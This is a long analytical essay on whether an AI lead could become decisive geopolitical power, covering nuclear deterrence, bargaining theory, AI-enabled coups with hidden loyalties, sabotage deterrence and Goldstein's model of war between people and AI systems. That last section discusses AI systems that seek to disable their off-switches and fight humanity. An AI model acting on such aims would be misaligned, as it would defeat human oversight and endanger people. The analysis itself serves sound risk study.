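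Cyber operations are the main exception, because a system that finds weaknesses in computer networks needs no factory. Chan and colleagues write that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. Fearon partly agrees. He writes that if one side could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the other side's communications, its conventional forces would become much more powerful, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether that is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, he expects a mildly calming effect, since commanders who can't be sure their own systems work have a reason not to start anything complicated.

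### Growth that widens the gap

A technical lead could also become power through wealth, though more slowly. In today's factories, human labour eventually limits output, however many machines the owner buys. If AI systems and robots could do nearly all the work, factories could produce the robots and parts for more factories, and output might double every few years or faster. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 30 percent a year while the other grew by 3 percent, the first would be about ten times as large as the second after a decade.

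The comparison changes if the rival follows the same path three months later. An economy that doubles every year, far faster than any in history, would then be only 19 percent larger than its rival. The same head start could mean a hundredfold lead in software, as calculated earlier. The economic lead would widen if growth kept accelerating, but factories and power plants usually take a year or more to build, which limits how fast the economy can double. Lasting economic dominance would therefore need something besides a short head start, such as control over the chips or materials that the rival needs.

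The country with the best AI might not grow fastest. A government that reinvests more of its national income and overrides planning objections could expand its industry sooner. China already produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, so it might gain more from slightly worse AI than the United States would from the best.

A leader could still make a temporary advantage last by taking things that only one party can hold. Hanson also listed this possibility: if something is worth much more than it costs to seize and defend, whoever gets there first gains a further advantage. Candidates include mineral deposits, broad patents, and sites for power generation on the high seas or in space. This could happen without violence, and other countries might be no poorer in absolute terms. But they would be easier to dominate later, which is a reason to settle who may claim what before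 anyone can claim most of it. Clear rules would give other states grounds to object while they could still act.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon's main objection applies even if the leader gets both the weapons and the wealth. Before 1945 a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the most damage on the enemy's cities. With nuclear weapons it can destroy the cities without winning a battle, and no reliable defence exists. A much weaker country can therefore make itself too dangerous to invade. North Korea has a tiny economy and fewer than half as many people as South Korea, and both the United States (about 14 times as populous) and China (about 50 times) dwarf it. In earlier times it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now it is fairly safe from invasion, and American superiority in every kind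 of weapon has not persuaded it to give up its bombs.

Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about what is at stake can outbid a richer and better-armed opponent. Economic growth and better conventional weapons do not change this, so a leader in AI that wanted to dominate a nuclear state would need to be able to destroy all of that state's nuclear weapons in a first strike or intercept nearly all of them.

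A first strike has to succeed against every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. Suppose the target has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon, it rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that the target can hit back. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so a government would have to risk its cities on an AI system's estimate of success. Fearon doubts that any AI could make such an estimate reliably.

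Assuming that the weapons would fail independently makes the attack look harder than it might be. If the attacker could disable the command system that links them, all the weapons would fail together. Fearon answers that governments can separate these systems from outside networks much more strictly than they do now. He also expects that the effects of a cyberattack would probably wear off, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before that happened.

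He is equally sceptical about a perfect defence, because the other side would respond. It could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons by other means. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon intends his argument to also cover superintelligence, and critics have challenged this claim most. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had asked how anyone could usefully define something that is, by hypothesis, beyond our conception.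 Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to think that any particular defence would fail. Fearon had already objected that if people can assume AI has any power that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and no way to meet them. He prefers to look for limits. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, no AI, however intelligent, would have the information to work out the result before the order goes out. Deterrence also favours the defender, who needs only to leave some doubt because an attacker must be nearly certain of success.

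Fearon's case is therefore strong against the extreme form of the second premise, in which one state uses AI to take over the world by force, but weaker against lesser forms. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and he accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory from a country without them, or a marginal piece of territory from a country that has them. He also accepts that AI could weaken existing deterrents, and that the race to repair them would be costly and dangerous. A nuclear arsenal also doesn't guarantee a state's rank, since the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it lost its empire and then broke apart.

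### Replacing soldiers and officials

Nuclear weapons don't protect people from their own government. Their main protection, besides law, is that rulers depend on other people to carry out orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

AI could remove this dependence. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group might use AI to take control of a state. First, a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to him alone, leaving nobody in the chain of command to refuse. Second, someone who helps build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, so that a government or army adopts them without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis. Third,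 if only a few people could use the most capable systems, they would have better advice and planning than anyone who might oppose them. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are best placed to attempt any of this.

Physical bottlenecks protect some institutions better than others. Software can take over much of an official's work, but a ruler who wants to do without soldiers needs large numbers of drones and robots. Until those exist, a coup would still need some human troops to take part, or at least not to intervene. The attempt would also be visible for longer, since building a robot army is harder to hide than changing a computer program.

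On the other hand, the plotters would need a much smaller lead than a state that wanted to dominate the world. Their opponents would be judges, legislators, journalists and other citizens rather than a rival superpower a few months behind. These people may have no access to the most advanced systems, so the gap between a company's unreleased models and those the public can use may matter more here than the gap between companies. Equally good AI in other countries would do little to stop the plotters, because foreign governments have no obligation to defend another country's constitution.

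Governments and companies could start on other checks now. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring their AI systems to obey the law, publishing key information about those systems, and using AI tools to strengthen the checks between branches of government. They also want citizens to have timely access to AI that is good enough to detect and contest abuses. These measures depend on governments being willing to limit themselves, and some powers meant to make AI safer could make political abuse easier. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favourite.

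Rivalry with other states could add to the danger at home. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. If such a programme absorbed the leading companies, it might well increase the country's lead, but it would also put the best systems under one chain of command and end the competition that now divides control of them. Fearon, who cites the work on AI-enabled coups, thinks that if AI did confer godlike powers, nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. A group that used AI to seize a nuclear-armed state would also inherit its arsenal, which would protect the group from foreign intervention as North Korea's arsenal now protects its rulers.

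## Why a fast shift in power could bring states to war

A lead in AI could frighten a rival even if it fell far short of world domination. But fear alone doesn't explain a war, because fighting would hurt both sides and they could try to negotiate a settlement instead. The third premise, that the prospect of concentrated power leads rivals to sabotage, coerce or attack, therefore needs an explanation of why they would fail to reach a settlement.

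### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, published thirty years before his chapter on AI and nuclear deterrence, Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen at all. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on the settlement it would produce. Fearon accepted that some wars happen because leaders are irrational or because the costs fall on other people, but he wanted to know why even rational leaders who weigh the costs for their whole country sometimes fight.

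Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. The width of this range, $40, is the combined cost of fighting. More generally, if the first state would win with probability p, and war would cost it c₁ and its opponent c₂ as shares of the prize, both prefer any division that gives the first state between p − c₁ and p + c₂. The first state can demand more as p rises, but the width of the range remains c₁ + c₂.

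The result requires that the states can divide what they are fighting over and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries' survival. Fearon thought these assumptions usually hold. To explain a war, then, one has to show both that the attacker expected to gain and what kept the two sides from agreeing to a deal both preferred to war.

### Three ways for bargaining to fail

One possible cause of war is **private information**. If both states in the example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct this mistake by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to bluff or keep secrets. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders underestimated Japan's army. Japan's government could do little to correct them, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed account of Japan's plan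 would have helped them counter it.

AI could make this problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles and aircraft much more easily than they can measure AI capabilities, so two rivals could each conclude that they were ahead. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its military networks. The opponent couldn't safely reveal the break-in, since the victim would then fix the weakness.

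Fearon's second explanation is that some **stakes are indivisible**. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. Fearon found this less convincing than his other explanations because states can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another, or take turns. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that even if the prize is indivisible, both sides would do better to draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war, than to fight. The difficulty is that the loser of the draw could still start a war.

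A decisive strategic advantage from AI looks like an indivisible prize, because two states cannot both be able to overcome all opposition. They could still run a joint project or agree to share the benefits, but only if each trusted the other to keep the agreement later.

Without that trust, states face a **commitment problem**, in which a bargain both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side will later be able to break it. Courts and police can enforce a contract within a country, but no such authority can enforce a bargain between states. Fearon compares states to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can prove that he won't.

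The gunslingers' problem leads to preemptive war if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose a state has a 70 percent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 percent chance if it waits for the other side to attack. If the two sides' combined losses from war equal 20 percent of the prize, then under any division of it, at least one side would gain more by attacking, because the 30-point advantage of surprise is larger than those losses. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first in 1914, but they had been at peace with the same weapons before that July.

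A concession can also create a commitment problem by making the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. An agreement to send a rival large numbers of advanced chips could raise the same worry.

The remaining form is preventive war, started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Powell shows that all three forms work in much the same way, through a large and rapid shift in power. He also explains why better information need not prevent war. In 1939 the British government became more certain about Hitler's aims and concluded that it could not satisfy him, which made war more likely.

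### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the income from a region. A war in the first period settles who receives the prize in both periods. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.4 in the first period and 0.9 in the second, and a war in either period costs each side 0.1.

If the declining state attacks now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and each state loses 0.1 by fighting. The declining state therefore expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1, and the rising state expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7. War would give them 1.8 in total and peace would give them 2, so a peaceful deal could leave both better off. For example, the declining state could take the whole prize in the first period and 0.2 of it in the second, which would give it 1.2 and the rising state 0.8.

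But the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 0.2. By the second period, the declining state would have only a 0.1 chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1, so its expected payoff from war would be zero and the rising state could demand and get the whole prize. At the start, the rising state can therefore credibly offer at most all of the first period's prize, worth 1.0. The declining state expects 1.1 from attacking then, so it attacks, and both states do worse than under the deal.

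As Fearon stresses, the declining state in this example fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, rather than an attack. Neither side has misjudged the other, and the rising state need not be unusually greedy.

A smaller shift is enough to cause war if more periods are at stake. Suppose there are N periods, the shift still comes after the first, and a war settles everything that follows. Attacking now is worth 0.6N − 0.1 to the declining state. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period and then (1 − q)(N − 1) − 0.1, the value to it of a later war, where q is the rising state's chance of winning after the shift. It attacks if q is above 0.4 × N/(N − 1).

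| Periods at stake | Rising state's chance now | Later chance above which the declining state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

With two periods, the declining state attacks only if the rising state's chance of winning will at least double, but with eleven, a rise of just over four percentage points is enough. The rising state can make a generous concession in the first period, but the value of that concession doesn't grow with the number of later periods, while the declining state's losses from the shift do.

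One assumption that makes war more likely here, taken from Fearon's model, is that the rising state makes the demands. If the declining state could make a final offer instead, it would keep 0.2 in the second period, because the rising state would expect only 0.8 from fighting. Waiting would then be worth 1.2 to the declining state, so it would not attack. With a third period and the same probabilities, the declining state would attack whichever state made the offer.

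The other assumption is that war costs 0.1 no matter how long the future is, which makes the cost trivial compared with a long series of prizes. Powell also considers wars that destroy a share of the prize in every later period, with the declining state making the offers. If that share is 10 percent, small shifts in power are no longer enough to cause war. The rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 11 percentage points in a single period (0.1/0.9), even if the future is endless and both sides care about it almost as much as the present.

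In 1914 Germany's leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Austria's leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but it could not have made the promise believable. Fearon does not think this problem alone caused the First World War, since Germany's leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

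### What an intelligence explosion would change

Economic growth usually shifts power slowly enough for states to adjust. Suppose a rising state's chance of winning a war increases by 5 percentage points in each of ten periods. In Powell's model, that is too slow to cause war if war destroys 10 percent of what the states are fighting over. The two states can revise their bargain a little each period. If the whole 50-point shift happens in one period, it is far above the threshold for war.

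An intelligence explosion could bring such a shift within months. It could also give a state more to lose by not fighting. If the state expected its rival to lock in a permanent advantage, it would weigh a war now against its losses over the whole future. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this case and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

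The destruction a war would cause gives states a reason not to fight, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. In Powell's model, if war destroyed 40 percent of everything, a state with a 60 percent chance of winning today would prefer to wait even if it were certain to lose a later war. This result holds only if a later war would be just as destructive for the rising state, so it depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive.

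Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to prevent a shift in power. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see no shift to prevent. An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's AI programme. And it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Yet in the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble over AI would be especially likely if the rival's systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

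"Clearly" is a hard condition to meet, because even with inside access, METR's staff could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so it might miss a real intelligence explosion or mistake a burst of ordinary progress for one.

War could also start over something other than AI, such as Taiwan. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. In such a crisis, a government that already feared its rival's AI would have another reason to fight now.

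The leader could try to reduce the danger by showing that it would not abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States do this, and suggests that making rivals somewhat more confident of its restraint might keep them from attacking. In the worked example it would not, because the rising state's good intentions do not remove its incentive to demand more later. But the example assumes that the two states want incompatible things. *Hedging for Better Bets* models two states that are unsure whether their interests conflict. The declining state responds with limited containment, which gives a hostile rival less reason to pretend to be friendly. Friendly behaviour then becomes believable, and the declining state has no reason to escalate to preventive war, even if the shift in power is large.

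Evidence of good intentions would be valuable to the United States and China if each could live with a much stronger rival that left it alone. It would help less if they disagree about who should control Taiwan, because each already knows what the other would do with more power.

Fearon mentions a remedy that does not depend on intentions, which is for a rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. European states did something similar in earlier centuries, when those that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too. With AI, the leading state might give its rival chips or access to its models. Domestic support for this would be hard to win, and the transfer would work only if it reduced the gap.

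### Deterrence by sabotage

A declining state may have less destructive options than war, such as sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival project that threatened to produce superintelligence first. If every state expected this, none would start such a project. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

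*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that a regime of such sabotage may arise by default. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present this regime as a danger to Americans as well as a policy for them. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask readers to imagine that Beijing is ahead and close to recursive self-improvement, and to consider what the United States would do.

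In the worked example, sabotage would have two opposite effects. It might stop the shift in power with a small fraction of the losses of a war, which makes sabotage more tempting. But a rising state that knows this has a reason not to begin the shift, and then nobody needs to sabotage it. The proposal works only if the second effect is larger.

That requires rivals to spot a dangerous project in time and stop it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, David Abecassis explains that other states must be able to detect and interrupt AI progress at some level, and that the interruption must prevent the development of more capable systems. Data centres are large and need a great deal of power, so satellites can find them. Better algorithms are much harder to detect. In an explosion driven by software, several copies of the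 crucial advance might exist before anyone outside the company heard of it, and bombing a data centre would not erase it.

Better security could make the regime more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider what would happen if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. States could then threaten only missile strikes. A government that might otherwise have secretly sabotaged a training run would have to either attack a nuclear power openly or do nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this dangerously unstable.

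The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also loose. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state would have to decide when research had gone too far, and its rival might sincerely disagree. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests reducing this danger by measures such as agreeing in advance on steps of escalation, making data centres more transparent, and building them far from cities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and these measures could make the threats less dangerous but not prevent them.

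Peter Wildeford makes the case against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have looked for alternatives. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues assessed MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later proposed mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They trace the danger to the belief that the first state to reach human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A country that expects to withstand a period of inferiority has less to fear from a shift in power and less reason to attack. Building resilience also doesn't threaten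 other states, though it would help little if the leader's advantage really were overwhelming.

A treaty could set rules for the use of force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft under which members could carry out narrow airstrikes against a state developing superintelligence, after all diplomacy had failed. The provision is explicit so that everyone knows when members may attack and when they must stop. The members would have to enforce the treaty themselves, and if a nuclear-armed member broke the rules, the others would face the same choice as they would without a treaty.

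### The record with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test, because they can shift power quickly and a rival can sometimes anticipate them. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States matched the declining state in the worked example, because its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb too. But the United States did not attack before the first Soviet test in August 1949.

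The theory can account for the American decision not to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, but only by considering the costs and what American leaders believed. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in 1946, too few to be sure of winning, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Only weeks before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still thought the most probable date was mid-1953. Moral objections and a public tired of war also mattered, and the model leaves both out. The case shows that a large shift in power does not always lead to war, even if the declining state has a weapon that its rival lacks.

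States have attacked smaller nuclear programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. States have also considered attacks and held back. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about action against China's programme but won no support, and China tested a bomb the following year.

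*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. It finds that attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, and if the country seeking the weapons was highly autocratic. Governments therefore consider who is about to become stronger as well as how large the shift in power will be. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about much today, so the first two conditions apply to them at least in part.

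States have bombed the nuclear programmes only of countries without nuclear weapons. This fits the theory, since the attackers could expect a limited response, but it makes these cases a poor guide to a strike on American or Chinese data centres. Covert sabotage has also been used against a country with nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American cyber operations against the nuclear programmes of Iran and of North Korea, which already had the bomb.

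*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how uncertainty about a rival's military investments can lead to war. Most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate investments, such as a weapons programme, that a state can choose not to make. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the investment is hidden, the state may hope to complete it before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The paper's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, where the invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme.

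By this argument, the threat of sabotage could deter a race to superintelligence if every state could see what the others were doing. MAIM's main weakness is that AI research is easier to hide than a nuclear reactor, and much of it has ordinary commercial uses. A company building better coding agents is also building tools for recursive self-improvement, so its government could not easily prove that the country had no recursive self-improvement project. In this model, the main danger is an attack on a state that was not trying to get decisively ahead.

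### Whether to start: Conitzer's game

The argument so far has assumed that the rising state grows stronger without having to decide whether to take a risk. But recursive self-improvement could harm whoever starts it. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer analyses the decision whether to start in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). In his model, two players, who could be companies or countries, each make this choice. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, but each process that is started causes an expected harm of h to each player.

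If the harms add up, each player gets 1 − 2h when both start. If only one starts, it gets 1 − h and the other gets −h. If neither starts, each gets 0. In a variant, each player gets 1 − h when both start, because two processes are no more dangerous than one. This could be the case if such processes either always end in disaster or never do.

| Harm h, and whether harms add up | Both start | One starts alone (starter, other) | Neither starts | Result |
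|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, add up | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | 0 each | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4, add up | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | 0 each | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3/2, add up | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Neither starts |
| 3/2, do not add up | −1/2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Stag Hunt |

In a **Prisoner's Dilemma**, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither started than that both did. If the harms add together, this happens when h is between 1/2 and 1. When h is below 1/2, both players gain if both start, and when h is above 1, even a player who cares only about itself does better by not starting.

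In a **Stag Hunt**, each player wants to do what the other does. If the harms do not add up and h is above 1, neither player wants to start alone. But if one player expects the other to start, its own restraint won't affect whether the disaster happens, so it does better to start too and take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles anyway, the other is no safer for refraining.

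The difference matters for policy because a promise is not enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by breaking it. Each side in a Stag Hunt wants to keep the promise as long as it expects the other to do the same. Fearon thought two states should be able to solve a Stag Hunt easily by talking. Conitzer suggests they might still fail because people in AI have become so used to everyone pressing ahead that they expect it to continue, even though the stakes have changed.

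He thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. He also sets the effect of the other player's success at 0, and notes that another value would not alter his argument. It would, however, change how often a dilemma arises. Suppose a rival's success harms a player as much as the player's own success benefits it, as it might in a contest for dominance. If the harms add up, every value of h between 0 and 1 produces a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rivalry alone can therefore trap two states in a race that neither wants, even if both think the technology is fairly safe.

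*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This is plausible if leaders believe the danger is high, but they may disagree about that, and Conitzer argues that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to call the process safe. A government that puts h at 1/4 will start, whatever its more worried rival does. Neither player in Conitzer's game can attack the other, but a worried rival in the real world could resort to sabotage, so a disagreement about safety could lead to conflict.

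### The companies' proposals to slow down together

In 2026, AI companies proposed slowing down together. Anthropic, for example, proposed a verified pause, and Conitzer notes that the company's post on recursive self-improvement encourages people to work out how to slow or pause the technology. Anthropic has not offered to stop alone, but it would hold back if the others did.

Such a statement is easy to make, and a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma could make it too. Companies would be more convincing if they accepted limits that hurt them and let outsiders check. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outside checks are possible but limited, since METR saw unreleased results but could not publish much of its evidence. Inspectors could perhaps verify a pause without publishing what they saw, but they would need wider access than METR had and the trust of every participant.

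Unlike states, companies in the same country have a government that can enforce agreements between them. The US government has shown little interest in doing so. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration argues that regulating AI risks losing ground to competitors, and that in September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown. His government has also loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

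An agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Supporters of racing point to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Rendall and colleagues reply that China's government does not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, though it might start if it believed the United States was. A pause that included China would need inspectors whom both governments trusted and a penalty for cheating that neither could escape.

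## Conflicts over AI, with AI systems and between AI systems

States are the obvious parties to a war over AI, because they have armies and no authority above them. But people could also fight each other over whether anyone should build superintelligence. Once AI systems pursue goals of their own, they could come into conflict with people and with each other. The bargaining theory described above applies to these cases too, because it assumes only that both sides lose something by fighting and that no outside party can enforce a deal.

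### De Garis's artilect war

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis (1989) predicted that the question of which species should dominate the planet would probably dominate twenty-first-century politics, and he called for a world conference on it. He later forecast a war over this question in *The Artilect War*. An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. De Garis expects people to split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects; Terrans, who oppose building them; and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. He thinks a war between Cosmists and Terrans late in the century will kill billions.

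His essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* argues that nobody can rule out artilects one day deciding to exterminate humanity. If the Cosmists insist on building them, he predicts, the Terrans will try to kill the Cosmists to save the species, and the Cosmists, expecting this, will prepare to defend themselves. About 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century, and de Garis expects deadlier weapons to push the number much higher.

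The motive he describes is believable, but it is not enough to cause a general war. Inside a country, opponents of superintelligence can try to win elections and pass a ban, which the police can then enforce. To fight a civil war they would need weapons, organisation and probably territory, and people who agree about AI may agree about little else. Theodore Kaczynski killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society between 1978 and 1995, but no army formed behind him.

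De Garis also treats the prize as indivisible, since artilects either exist or they don't. But the two camps could bargain over the pace of development, safeguards and inspections, or might even separate. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an interview in which de Garis foresaw the Cosmists escaping a Terran-dominated Earth. Finney compared this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that AI systems in space would leave Earth alone for some time.

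The disputes of 2026 are about de Garis's question, but the two sides do not match his camps. Anthropic, for example, builds some of the most advanced systems but has also proposed a verified pause. A Cosmist would risk human extinction to create something greater, whereas the companies publicly justify going ahead by saying that they can manage the danger or that others will continue if they stop. Evidence could change people's minds about both claims more easily than about whether humanity deserves to remain dominant.

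Among current proposals, the draft treaty discussed above comes closest to a Terran attack. It would permit airstrikes on a state developing superintelligence, but governments would do the fighting. De Garis's argument is therefore more useful for explaining why some people might support a preventive war than for forecasting who would fight it.

### Why people and AI systems might fail to reach a deal

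In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a war between humanity and AI systems. He considers systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can plan around what others will do, and that have roughly human-level power. He expects conflicting goals because developers shape an AI's goals only indirectly, through training, and can produce goals they didn't intend. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and less interference.

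He leaves out AI systems that are vastly stronger than people, because people could not harm such systems enough to give them a reason to bargain. The argument therefore covers a middle range of power, and AI systems might pass through that range within months during an intelligence explosion. That would leave less time for a war, but also less time to negotiate.

AI systems would not need a state or a government to fight a war. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and that loosely coordinated groups can fight as guerrillas. He thinks a civil war could begin if existing states kept AI systems in conditions like slavery.

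Humans and an AI might disagree about who would win a war between them. No such war has ever happened, scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. Goldstein accepts that this might leave both sides equally unsure and still able to agree on a deal. But he also expects them to analyse evidence differently and to bluff, and he expects people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks an AI can never be more than a tool will put humanity's chance of winning at 100 percent. If war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, no deal can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent. People who were certain of victory could then reach no deal with an AI that put its own chance above 25 percent.

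Recursive self-improvement would also create a commitment problem, because people would expect AI systems to demand better terms once they grew stronger. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in capability would be especially dangerous, and he cites tests on which models improved abruptly with more training. Given Ord's warning about scales, some of these jumps could be smooth rises on another measure.

Some of the things people and AI systems are most likely to negotiate over would shift power between them. An AI system might want the right to improve itself, or to disable its off-switch. Allowing even a little self-improvement would bring about some of the shift people fear, while accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI system in every later dispute. Finland faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union demanded islands near Leningrad, because giving them up would have weakened Finland in later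 disputes.

Goldstein's last main cause concerns how bad a war would become once it started. Wars often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by limiting the war only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

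People and AI systems might lack the shared markers that support this expectation. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities. This is the weakest part of the argument, because AI systems would still depend on data centres, chip factories and power stations, which an enemy could threaten or spare. Building data centres far from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends for other reasons, would help create a line that both sides could recognise.

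Goldstein suggests creating more such lines. People could publish "price lists" that match each human city to a computing cluster, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. They could also give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, but this would make the AI side stronger. His proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities and rule out recursive self-improvement avoids that problem, but it would require rival states to agree, which has so far proved hard.

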